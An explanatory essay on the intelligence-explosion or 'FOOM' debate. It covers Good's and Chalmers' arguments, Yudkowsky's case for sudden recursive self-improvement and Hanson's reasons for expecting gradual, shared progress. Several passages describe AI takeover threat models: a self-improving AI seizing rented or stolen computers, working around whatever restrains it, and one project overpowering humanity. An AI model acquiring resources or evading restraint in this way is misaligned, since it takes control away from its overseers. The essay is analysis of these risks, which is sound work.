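# The FOOM argument for a sudden intelligence explosion, and why some who doubt it still expect AI to change a great deal

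## What an intelligence explosion is, and what FOOM adds to the idea

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so strongly that years of progress happen in months or less. FOOM, or hard takeoff, is the fastest version, in which one AI system goes from about human ability to far above it in days, weeks or months. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book of their exchange, uses "foom" to mean generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. Many people who doubt that speed still expect AI to change a great deal. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky is hard to follow because several different ideas go by the same terms.

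### Good's argument and its hidden premise

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described the idea in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Later writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which they usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine the last invention that people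 need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought that such a machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Good did not spell out that the explosion comes from repetition. Ord (2026) points this out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at AI research along with everything else. The philosopher David Chalmers had already written the repetition out as a formal argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He starts from a system that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human and surpasses its own designer by some margin.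 If each system that surpasses its designer by that margin can build another that surpasses it by the same margin, then after enough steps there is a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument depends on its middle supposition, which Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In other words, each improvement has to make the next one at least as easy. Chalmers saw several ways in which this could be false. Intelligence might have a ceiling. Gains might shrink, so that a 10% increase in one generation leads to only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He replied that the thesis need not hold for ever, or for every kind of machine. If it holds for one kind over, for example,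 a hundred steps, and a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, the conclusion still follows.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs an ability that can be used to increase itself, plausibly programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises with the first. This helps the argument against critics who deny that "intelligence" names one thing, but somebody then has to show which abilities rise together. Chalmers found it easier to believe that the ability to do science would rise in this way than the ability to be happy.

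### Three outcomes from the same starting point

An example shows how much the hidden premise matters. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability. The table gives the total gain if each later round adds half as much as the one before, the same amount, or one and a half times as much.

| Rounds completed | Gains halve | Gains stay equal | Gains grow by half |
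|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 131.9 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 100 | 1,133 |

When the gains halve, the total approaches 20 but never passes it. When they stay equal, ability climbs at a steady rate as long as the rounds continue. Ability grows faster and faster only in the last column. Yet every machine in all three columns designs a machine better than itself, so Good's observation about machine design is true in each of them and is not enough by itself to show which column we are in.

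Chalmers noted that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. On that scale, runaway growth becomes close to a straight line. He answered by accepting only measures that roughly match our ordinary sense of what "far more intelligent than a human" means. This is reasonable, but it leaves the scale partly a matter of judgement.

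The table also counts rounds without showing how long each one takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the difference this can make with a nuclear pile, though he warned that he did not mean it as an argument by analogy. In a pile, *k* is the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron gives rise. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one, like the column of halving gains. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products, and without these delayed neutrons *k* would have been below one. If the promptly released neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast for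 the same *k*.

Yudkowsky used *k* to label three broad positions on AI. Returns well below one produce an "intelligence fizzle", and returns slightly above one produce an "intelligence combustion". An "intelligence explosion", the scenario he also calls "AI-go-FOOM", requires returns far above one on short timescales.

Yudkowsky made an earlier argument, in 1996, that was only about speed. As Chalmers retells it, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AIs as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the AIs now run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the whole series ends within four years. Chalmers called this a speed explosion and treated it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. He added that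 the laws of physics would stop the series at some point, and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends in his later work.

### Four claims that people run together

People discussing these ideas easily confuse four claims: that AI helps to build AI; that AI research is fully automated; that progress becomes self-sustaining and accelerates; and that one system becomes far superhuman within days to months. Someone can accept any of the first three and reject the fourth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues offer a table of definitions because they found that people used the existing terms inconsistently. Their distinctions are a good guide to the first three claims.

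The weakest claim is that AI helps to build AI, which is already true. Ord's examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and include a more efficient way of multiplying matrices found in 2022. More recently, AI systems have written code for their successors and run experiments on how to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues call this a feedback loop, in which a system's output later becomes an input to it. They add that most technologies arguably have such loops. For example, better machine tools help to make better machine tools, but people don't infer an explosion from that.

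Full automation of AI research is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define *automatability* as AI's ability to make technological improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Showing that AI could do all the research would not show that it was doing so, because people might keep their laboratory jobs for some time if firms adopted the technology slowly or regulators required human involvement.

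Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a state in which AI systems are sufficient to make progress in AI speed up, with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. The condition about inputs matters because an industry that adds researchers and chips every year can speed up with little help from its own products. Cunningham and colleagues differ here from Good, who concluded that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an explosion. Even if machines did all the research, progress could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them. It could also slow if the work had to wait for a scarce input, known as a bottleneck; computing power for experiments is one candidate. Acceleration could in principle begin while people still do part of the work, since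 the definition rules out growth in human labour but not human labour itself. It could also be a spurt that ends when returns fall.

FOOM adds a very short timescale and a single system that pulls far ahead of everything else. If AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubled in twelve months, then in eleven, then in ten, with no new inputs from outside, the acceleration would be self-sustaining but too slow to count as FOOM. Yudkowsky's FOOM scenario is faster because the AI reinvests its gains in what it can reach immediately, such as its own software or more rented (or stolen) computers, without waiting for new chip factories. The single system was the central issue when he and Hanson debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in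 the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose AI becomes able to reprogram itself. Hanson thought there was a small chance of this, but enough to justify having some people work on it.

So someone can accept Good's argument and still reject FOOM. Chalmers comes close to doing so. He argues that vastly superhuman AI would come "soon after" slightly superhuman AI, by which he means "within decades". He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, and reports that some would say days. His version of the argument does not establish which of these timescales is right.

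The main alternative to FOOM, among people who expect far superhuman AI, is a gradual takeoff. "Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A gradual takeoff differs from FOOM in the order of events. Slightly weaker systems precede each step and already have large effects, so the world has changed a good deal before the strongest AI arrives, whereas in FOOM that AI's predecessors have not changed the world much. Duration is a less reliable way to tell the two apart. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a "soft" takeoff as lasting years or decades, but many who call themselves gradualists expect the whole passage to be over in a few years.

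Authors use two terms in incompatible ways, and one is "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues report that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, whereas Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process. Ord deliberately uses it broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains fade. The broad sense is safer, and it means that AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. The process may speed up, hold steady or die away.

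"Intelligence explosion" is also used in two senses. Cunningham and colleagues use it in the mathematical sense, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Models that predict it can fit part of the path very well, but something they leave out takes over before capabilities reach infinity. Arguments about what will happen therefore mostly concern the looser sense, in which years of progress happen in months or less. A writer who says that an intelligence explosion is impossible may mean only that capabilities can't go to infinity.

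### Effects without an explosion

None of these definitions covers what AI does for people who are not building AI. That matters because an AI system can become more useful without improving itself. GPT-4, which comes up often in arguments about takeoff, is an example. Released by OpenAI in March 2023, it was a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. On its own, such a model can only produce text, based on its training and what the user has typed. To give it tools and web access, developers surround it with software that carries out the requests it writes, such as a web search or a piece of code to run, and returns the results. The model stays the same, but the deployed system, which is the model plus that software, can look things up and act on other programs.

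Self-improvement could also be fast without having a large effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration confined to "narrow" capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, while the "broad" ones on which the economy depends lag behind. Yudkowsky's scenarios link speed and effect more closely. In his fizzle scenario, AI does not replace most skilled mental work, and life continues mostly as before for centuries. In his combustion scenario, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, AIs take on a growing share of the world's mental labour, and the economy comes to double in somewhere between a month and a year. But he also warned that these positions combine several things that might vary independently. The returns to self-improvement could be low and AI could still be good at a great many jobs, so someone can doubt the speed and still expect large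 changes.

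## Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement would be sudden

Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement would be sudden starts from the difference between improving a tool and improving the mind that makes the tools. He first made the argument in blog posts in November and December 2008, during his debate with Hanson, and returned to it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. In *New report*, his announcement of the 2013 paper, he called it a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate. The paper's central question is whether the returns die out or grow explosively when a mind invests in its own intelligence.

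### A mind that rewrites itself

The argument uses a quantity that Yudkowsky calls optimization power, the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue had this power on a chessboard, because it could win while Garry Kasparov, the world champion, tried to stop it. Natural selection has it too, though it has no mind, because it produces organisms far better at reproducing than random DNA would. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, which excludes Deep Blue. He admits that this definition may not suit arguments about growth, because historical data don't show how narrow a target a process has hit.

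In the past, the process that did the optimizing stayed much the same while its products improved. Natural selection worked by mutation, recombination and survival throughout the evolution of mammals, and it did not become better at selecting mutations once *Homo erectus* existed. Human design is much faster. By the standard formula, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. But people's inventions, including farming, science and computers, did not enlarge or rewire the brains that produced them.

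Tools that help people make better tools are a harder case. Hanson's example in 2008 was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built software to help itself build better software but never came close to pulling ahead of the rest of the world. In a comment printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Yudkowsky put this down partly to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into it as an input or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools saved his engineers time, but they still had to think of the next tool with the same brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code would be changing the system that comes up with the ideas.

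In 2008 Yudkowsky also described this as a change of equation. Suppose that a steady outside effort raises a system's ability *y* along some curve over time, *y = F(t)*. If the system's own ability then supplies the effort, one might naively rewrite this as *dy/dt = F(y)*, so that the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. How ability then grows depends on the shape of *F*.

| Ability under steady outside effort | Rate once the system improves itself | What follows |
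|---|---|---|
| Approaches a ceiling | Never exceeds a fixed value | Steady growth at best |
| *y = √t* | *dy/dt = √y* | Ability grows with the square of time |
| *y = t* | *dy/dt = y* | Exponential growth |
| *y = eᵗ* | *dy/dt = eʸ* | Ability becomes infinite at a finite date |

So self-reference is not enough to produce an explosion. Yudkowsky's own example of a failure was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into a faster form. It can be run on itself, but then it hits a bottleneck. One commenter on *Why AI may not foom*, a post on LessWrong, thought that treating such schematic equations as meaningful was a bad mistake. That is a fair complaint about the exact curves, because *F* takes a time in one equation and an ability in the other. But the equations still make clear that we need to settle how hard each further improvement is.

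### What a unit of thinking buys

Yudkowsky calls this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses some of its thinking to improve itself, and the improvement gives it more or better thinking to use. He begins with a pessimistic case, in which the return is only the logarithm of the effort. If a million units of thinking produce an improvement worth six units (the logarithm to base ten), reinvesting those six gives the AI 1,000,006 units, which produce an improvement worth only 6.000003, so the process stalls almost immediately.

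Yudkowsky thinks the returns are much higher, partly because an AI could use its gains in ways people can't. It could use more computing power to run more copies of itself, run one mind faster, or run a larger one, and it could also redesign how it thinks. He ranked more copies lowest and better design highest, with size and speed in between. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones, but several slow ones often can't do the work of a fast one. No number of chimpanzees can match the intellectual output of a person. He presented this as an informal judgement.

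The time an investment takes matters as much as the gain it brings. An AI that could choose between a hundredfold gain in a year and a 0.1% gain in an hour should take the second if it can keep repeating the gain, because 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expects the AI to put off building new chip factories.

Yudkowsky concluded from these premises that self-improvement was extremely unlikely to proceed at a human pace. According to the summary in a repost of his 1 December 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or FOOM when someone turns it on itself. By 2013 he allowed for a border region in which a mind improves itself slowly and steadily, but he thought the region could be narrow and that any mind in it would be moving towards FOOM. His prediction is about a mind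 working without outside help, so AI systems that write code for their successors while people choose the research and supply the computers do not yet test it.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky illustrated this either-or prediction with a nuclear pile. He used chain reactions repeatedly in 2008, as *Why AI may not foom* points out, and in 2013 he worked through the example. If each neutron produces an average of *k* new neutrons, and *k* is below 1, a chain started by a single neutron adds up to 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons and then ends. The total is about 100 when *k* is 0.99 and about 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, so a small increase in *k* can turn a long chain that ends into one that sustains itself.

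Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge, had calculated that his pile would pass this point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. On 2 December 1942 his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 pm Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would not level off. It doubled about 14 times, growing about 16,000-fold, before the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

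Fermi knew that the next rise in neutron counts would not stop, because he understood what produced the curve. Someone who had only the chart would have seen each earlier rise stop and might well have expected the next to do the same. Yudkowsky concludes that past self-improvements that stopped are poor evidence that the next one will, and that we should look for the causes behind growth curves instead of extending the curves. He also concedes that nobody understands cognitive algorithms as Fermi understood neutrons, so we can't infer from the comparison how close AI is to the threshold, or whether there is one.

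It also assumes that *k* stays constant once it has passed one. In the pile, *k* was nearly constant for half an hour, because the reaction used up hardly any of the uranium and each neutron was as effective as the last. Research uses up its best opportunities, since nobody can discover the same improvement twice. If each discovery makes the next harder to find, *k* could start above one and fall below it as the AI improves. Yudkowsky points out, however, that an AI that wanted to grow would look for a way around whatever was holding it back, unlike uranium, which does not try to push the control rod back out. The pile shows how a threshold can work, but it is not evidence that minds have a high *k*.

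### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's most important evidence is the history of our own species. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and much the same overall anatomy, but only humans have travelled to the Moon. The later improvements also took no longer than the earlier ones. By his figures, 3.2 million years separated *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separated *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He accepted that these species are arbitrary markers, and relied more on the record of brain sizes, which grew at a steady or slightly rising rate.

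Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and more thinking were worth little, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains instead grew fourfold over human evolution, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the same effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Yudkowsky singled this out as an idea he expected to be new to his readers. The argument is ingenious, but it shows only the direction of the effect. He acknowledged that it gives almost no numbers for how much a larger brain adds when its design stays the same.

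He also granted that natural selection probably favored intelligence more and more strongly as our ancestors increasingly used it to compete. The steady growth in brain size may therefore reflect stronger selection rather than easier improvements. He still thought the evidence ruled out sharply falling returns. A mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, so evolution would have almost stopped if the advantages had become tiny. That leaves roughly constant returns, like the *y = t* row in the table above, where self-improvement gives exponential growth. Whether that growth is sudden depends on its doubling time, which cannot be estimated for a machine from fossils.

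The main objection is that the gap between chimpanzees and people is a bad measure of how much a better brain adds to ability. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. Technology was a by-product that selection did not favour along the way, so its abrupt appearance is unsurprising. AI developers earn money from each useful step and have every reason to take the small ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fast but continuous change, has made this argument. Yudkowsky restated it in 2021 with an analogy to aircraft, in which evolution happened to produce a jet engine without selecting for speed, but an industry that profits from speed would build propeller planes first.

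The objection also rests on culture. No one person could have discovered and harnessed electricity. People did it because there are many of them and because speech and writing let each generation start from what earlier ones knew. Yudkowsky considered this view at length. If learning to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, most of the human advantage comes from a single past gain, and we should not expect an AI with a better brain to repeat it.

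He replied that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. Humans may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge. They pass on skills through years of teaching, whereas AIs could copy them outright. He noted that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing did, which would be odd if the important step had already been taken. Machines could also cross thresholds that no human has crossed, such as editing their own source code or expanding onto new hardware.

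This reply shows that more large gains are possible, but it does not make the chimpanzee comparison a good measure of their size, because it leaves open that culture explains much of the gap. In 2021 Yudkowsky accepted a weak form of the aircraft version, calling GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4, a "paper airplane" that evolution could not have produced. But he saw no reason why the propeller planes must transform the world economy before the jets arrive. He also allowed that one might have expected evolution to go further once it had produced humans, and he took this as a mild caution against his view.

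### Chess programs and Moore's law

*The Curve of Capability* observes that each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points to a chess program's rating on the Elo scale, so steady gains in rating need exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky accepted this pattern, which at first looks like evidence for the pessimist, but pointed to improvements in software. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. A player rated 500 points higher would be expected to score about 95%, although the comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different sets of opponents.

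Go is a clearer example. *The Curve of Capability* describes how some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s gained nothing from a faster processor. Programmers then adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many random continuations, and more computing power began to improve play. This history shows that better ideas can help more than better hardware. But people wrote all of these programs, so it does not show whether a program could have kept finding such ideas for itself.

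Another objection in the comments on *Why AI may not foom* is that such gains must have a limit, since a program running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. Yudkowsky does not deny that limits exist, but he thinks they are far above human ability because our brains are poorly suited to much of what we now ask of them. Most people, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having 100 trillion connections in their brains. He sees no reason for improvement to suddenly get harder just past the human level.

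Yudkowsky uses Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, mainly as an illustration. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart showed the trend continuing unchanged after machines had a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds designing them got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two rates to match. In his view, engineers set the pace of the trend, so faster engineers should speed it up.

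Exponential progress in chips does not settle this as easily as Yudkowsky implies. Intel's research spending also rose exponentially, so the progress could have happened even if the problems kept getting harder. His report that computing power doubled in less time than the investment did is more useful. If designers running on those chips kept up that ratio, each round would return more than was put into it. But he does not rely on this, because chip factories are slow to build and the speed of a single processor had largely stopped rising in 2004.

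Some of the evidence Yudkowsky lists counts against a sudden explosion. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. This suggests that exponentially more science produces roughly constant progress. He blamed the way human institutions work more than the difficulty of the problems, but admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. His argument depends heavily on this guess, because if the problems were getting harder, AIs doing research would face the same difficulty.

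### Where the speed would come from

Even high returns could arrive slowly, so the argument also needs reasons to expect a sudden change. One is spare computing power, which LessWrong lists among Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff. If good software is the last requirement to be met, the computers of that time may be far more powerful than a human-level AI needs, and its owners could immediately run it faster, make it larger or start many copies. On this reasoning, the later AI arrives, the more sudden its arrival will be. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not rule out the opposite case, in which a large organisation uses enormous amounts of hardware from the start and has little to spare. He replied that an AI with poor algorithms and a great deal of hardware would have even more to gain from better algorithms.

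Yudkowsky also pointed to fast serial thought, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A neuron can fire about a hundred times a second, so a brain can take at most about a hundred such steps a second, even though billions of neurons work side by side. In 2013 an ordinary processor could carry out about a billion steps a second. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as much as would fit between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. In *Hard Takeoff*, his post of 2 December 2008, he suspected that a well-designed AI on a midsize cluster of computers could think faster than people even with less total computing power than a brain.

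Faster thinking would not speed up every part of research. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would wait just as long for a telescope. Yudkowsky recognised that the time needed to build better instruments might prevent the fastest kind of growth, as the delayed neutrons did in the pile. He answered that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that equipment is not usually the scarce resource. He also argued that an AI that could predict how proteins fold might take a short cut by ordering custom proteins by post, and soon have molecular machines. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, has since learned to predict the structure of most single proteins, but molecular machines of the kind he described have not followed. AlphaFold is not the general superintelligence he had in mind, but this suggests that protein folding was a less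 decisive barrier than he supposed.

Yudkowsky argued that copying would let a team of AIs give every member the skill of its best one, which a human team can't do. His example was a 1999 chess game played over the internet between Kasparov and more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest member would have alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussion forum, and added that this substantially weakened the example.

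Finally, a single insight can lead to many others. *Hard Takeoff* predicts a discontinuity at the point where an AI understands the theory of AI as human researchers do, because it could then redesign its methods as well as tidy its code. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky seemed to imagine an AI whose abilities are mostly written in its code. Large language models have since strengthened this objection. Their developers write a fairly short program, and the models get most of their abilities from training. A model that understood AI theory would therefore probably still have to train a successor, which takes time and computing power.

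These sources of speed also explain why Yudkowsky expects one project to pull away. If growth is steep enough, a project with a seven-day lead can become far more capable than the next one before it catches up. Hanson thought that innovations would spread between many competitors, and by 2013 the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved Yudkowsky some way towards that view, though he still leaned towards a single winner. He gave no firm timetable for getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, which he said might take months or years, or days or seconds.

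### What he later changed

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that AI based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He had expected progress to come mainly from better algorithms, and in 2013 he still described hardware as the smaller contributor in AI. He took the surprise as a sign that reality can be more extreme than the parts of his view he was sure of, not as a point for his critics. Even so, much of the improvement came before any AI was redesigning itself, a different route from the one he had described in 2008.

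Yudkowsky adjusted his account. Ability might first rise a long way without self-improvement, because developers train larger systems for longer. He was comfortable with this phase taking months or perhaps a couple of years. An AI could improve itself the rest of the way to superintelligence only after passing some level of ability, and he did not expect that later phase to take years. He thought the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff was that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lost one game to the champion Lee Sedol, because this showed an AI taking some time to pass through the range of human ability.

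His view of where FOOM would begin changed less. Yudkowsky thought the argument needed much less than Good's starting point, a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. In 2013 his upper bound was an AI equivalent of John von Neumann, the mathematician he often used as an example of the highest human ability, working faster than a person and on many lines of thought at once. His median guess was well below that, but well above an optimizing compiler. In 2021 he said that the level "should not be very far above" human and may be below it. He thought a von Neumann who could run some thoughts at high speed, read his own source code and test altered copies of himself could very likely start FOOM. He was less sure about lower levels of ability. Systems that match experts in many tasks without setting off FOOM therefore make the lower part of his range less plausible, but do not refute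 the upper part.

Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe has come to depend less on a sudden explosion. In 2013 the intelligence explosion was one of four theses behind his concern about AI's goals. The others were that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goals, that human values are too complicated to put into a simple instruction, and that most goals give an AI reason to seek resources. The explosion made the goals of the first self-improving AI decisive, because people would have no time to react. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025, argues that developers who use anything like present methods cannot control what an AI comes to want, and that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. Both claims could be true even if superintelligence took ten years to arrive, rather than days or weeks.

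A sudden explosion would leave developers no time to study slightly weaker systems, while a gradual takeoff would give them many chances to find out what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those lessons would be enough, because a safeguard that works on an AI too weak to overpower people must also work on the first attempt with one strong enough to do so. Someone who rejects FOOM can therefore still accept their conclusion, but has more reason to question their doubts about those lessons.

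## Hanson's objection that progress comes from many contributors

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would one day make the economy grow far faster than it does now, but he doubted that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought they disagreed most, in their 2008 exchange, about whether a single hand-coded AI, meaning one that people program rather than copy from a brain, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

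Hanson still holds this view. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he gives the "foom" fear a probability of "much less than one percent" because it requires several unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier one, works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working as the gains multiply. It would also have to become an agent with its own goals, and those goals would have to change radically as it grew. His post *AI Risk Again* adds that the project behind the AI would have to stop rivals from using the key innovation during the explosion.

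The more conditions a list like this has, the less likely they are all to hold. Five independent conditions, each with a one in three chance, would all hold only about 0.4% of the time. But these conditions are probably not independent, since a much better way of improving at one kind of task might also work on others. The conditions about agency and goals also concern danger more than speed, so the 2023 figure is not a straightforward update of the 2008 one.

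### A company that makes tools for making tools

Hanson began the debate by imagining a company called UberTool. The company has chosen a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others, and it plans to spend millions improving them together. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main advances to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

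Hanson argued that feedback loops of this kind are common, but that the bursts of improvement they produce usually run out. By his count, at most three bursts in history have been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. Anyone who would reject UberTool therefore needs to explain why a self-improving AI project is more likely to succeed.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools do not seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart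 much, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's team lost its funding, so its history is a weak test of what such a loop could do. It is better evidence for Hanson's claim about where improvements come from, since Engelbart had many of the big ideas decades before they were of much use to most people. Yudkowsky mainly replied that Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains. He also said that UberTool would need an invention on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a standard. Hanson answered that he did not see why early successes should give AIs a bigger advantage than they give human teams of toolmakers.

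### Why rivals would keep up

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson points out that a tractor can have thousands of parts, and that even a spectacular improvement to one of them usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Similarly, if one step takes a tenth of the time a job needs, doing that step instantly saves only a tenth of the time. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so Hanson expects it to improve more smoothly than anything else. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he could not trace any short-term acceleration to a particular technology.

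Hanson thinks of minds in much the same way. In his view, a mind's capability comes mostly from its content, meaning the knowledge, skills and habits it has built up, and only a little from a few deep insights into how to design it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later LessWrong post comparing the two men's predictions, quotes an example he gave at the 2011 Jane Street debate. If some people had better-designed brains but lived in a forest, cut off from everyone else, Hanson thought the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more accumulated culture to draw on. Yudkowsky had already argued that humans outcompete species with millions of years' head start because human brains have a better design. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from human ability, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. Hanson thought that powerful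 design insights were rare and that most useful ones were small.

If ability is mostly content, a project can gain a lot by buying or copying content from others. During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed what affects how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead is smaller when information leaks, when firms share technical standards, and when they need to buy from one another. It is larger when early wins make later wins easier, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when something valuable is easy to seize and defend.

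Hanson thought that the gaps between leaders and their competitors had shrunk over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. Farming and industry also gave their pioneers an advantage, but the gaps were much smaller, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He expected something similar with AI, with AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy all improving together. Yudkowsky called this view a "collective FOOM".

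### An economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson expects enormous growth from this collective process. He divides human history into three eras, each with a roughly steady economic doubling time, and thinks there could be a fourth. The table gives his figures from IEEE Spectrum.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the era before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
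| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast | 10 so far |

If the next era is also between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last, Hanson says, the world economy will double in a week to a month. If the transition were as gradual, by his measure, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and it might grow a million-fold over the following two years.

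Hanson looked for a cause that could affect the whole economy at once, and settled on machines that replace human labour. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, whereas manufacturing made up less than a tenth of American output when he wrote. He thought the most likely route was brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain built from a detailed scan. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars to make, and the millionth copy only thousands. Firms could then make new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of those workers would fall as computers got cheaper. A larger computer industry would also improve its products faster.

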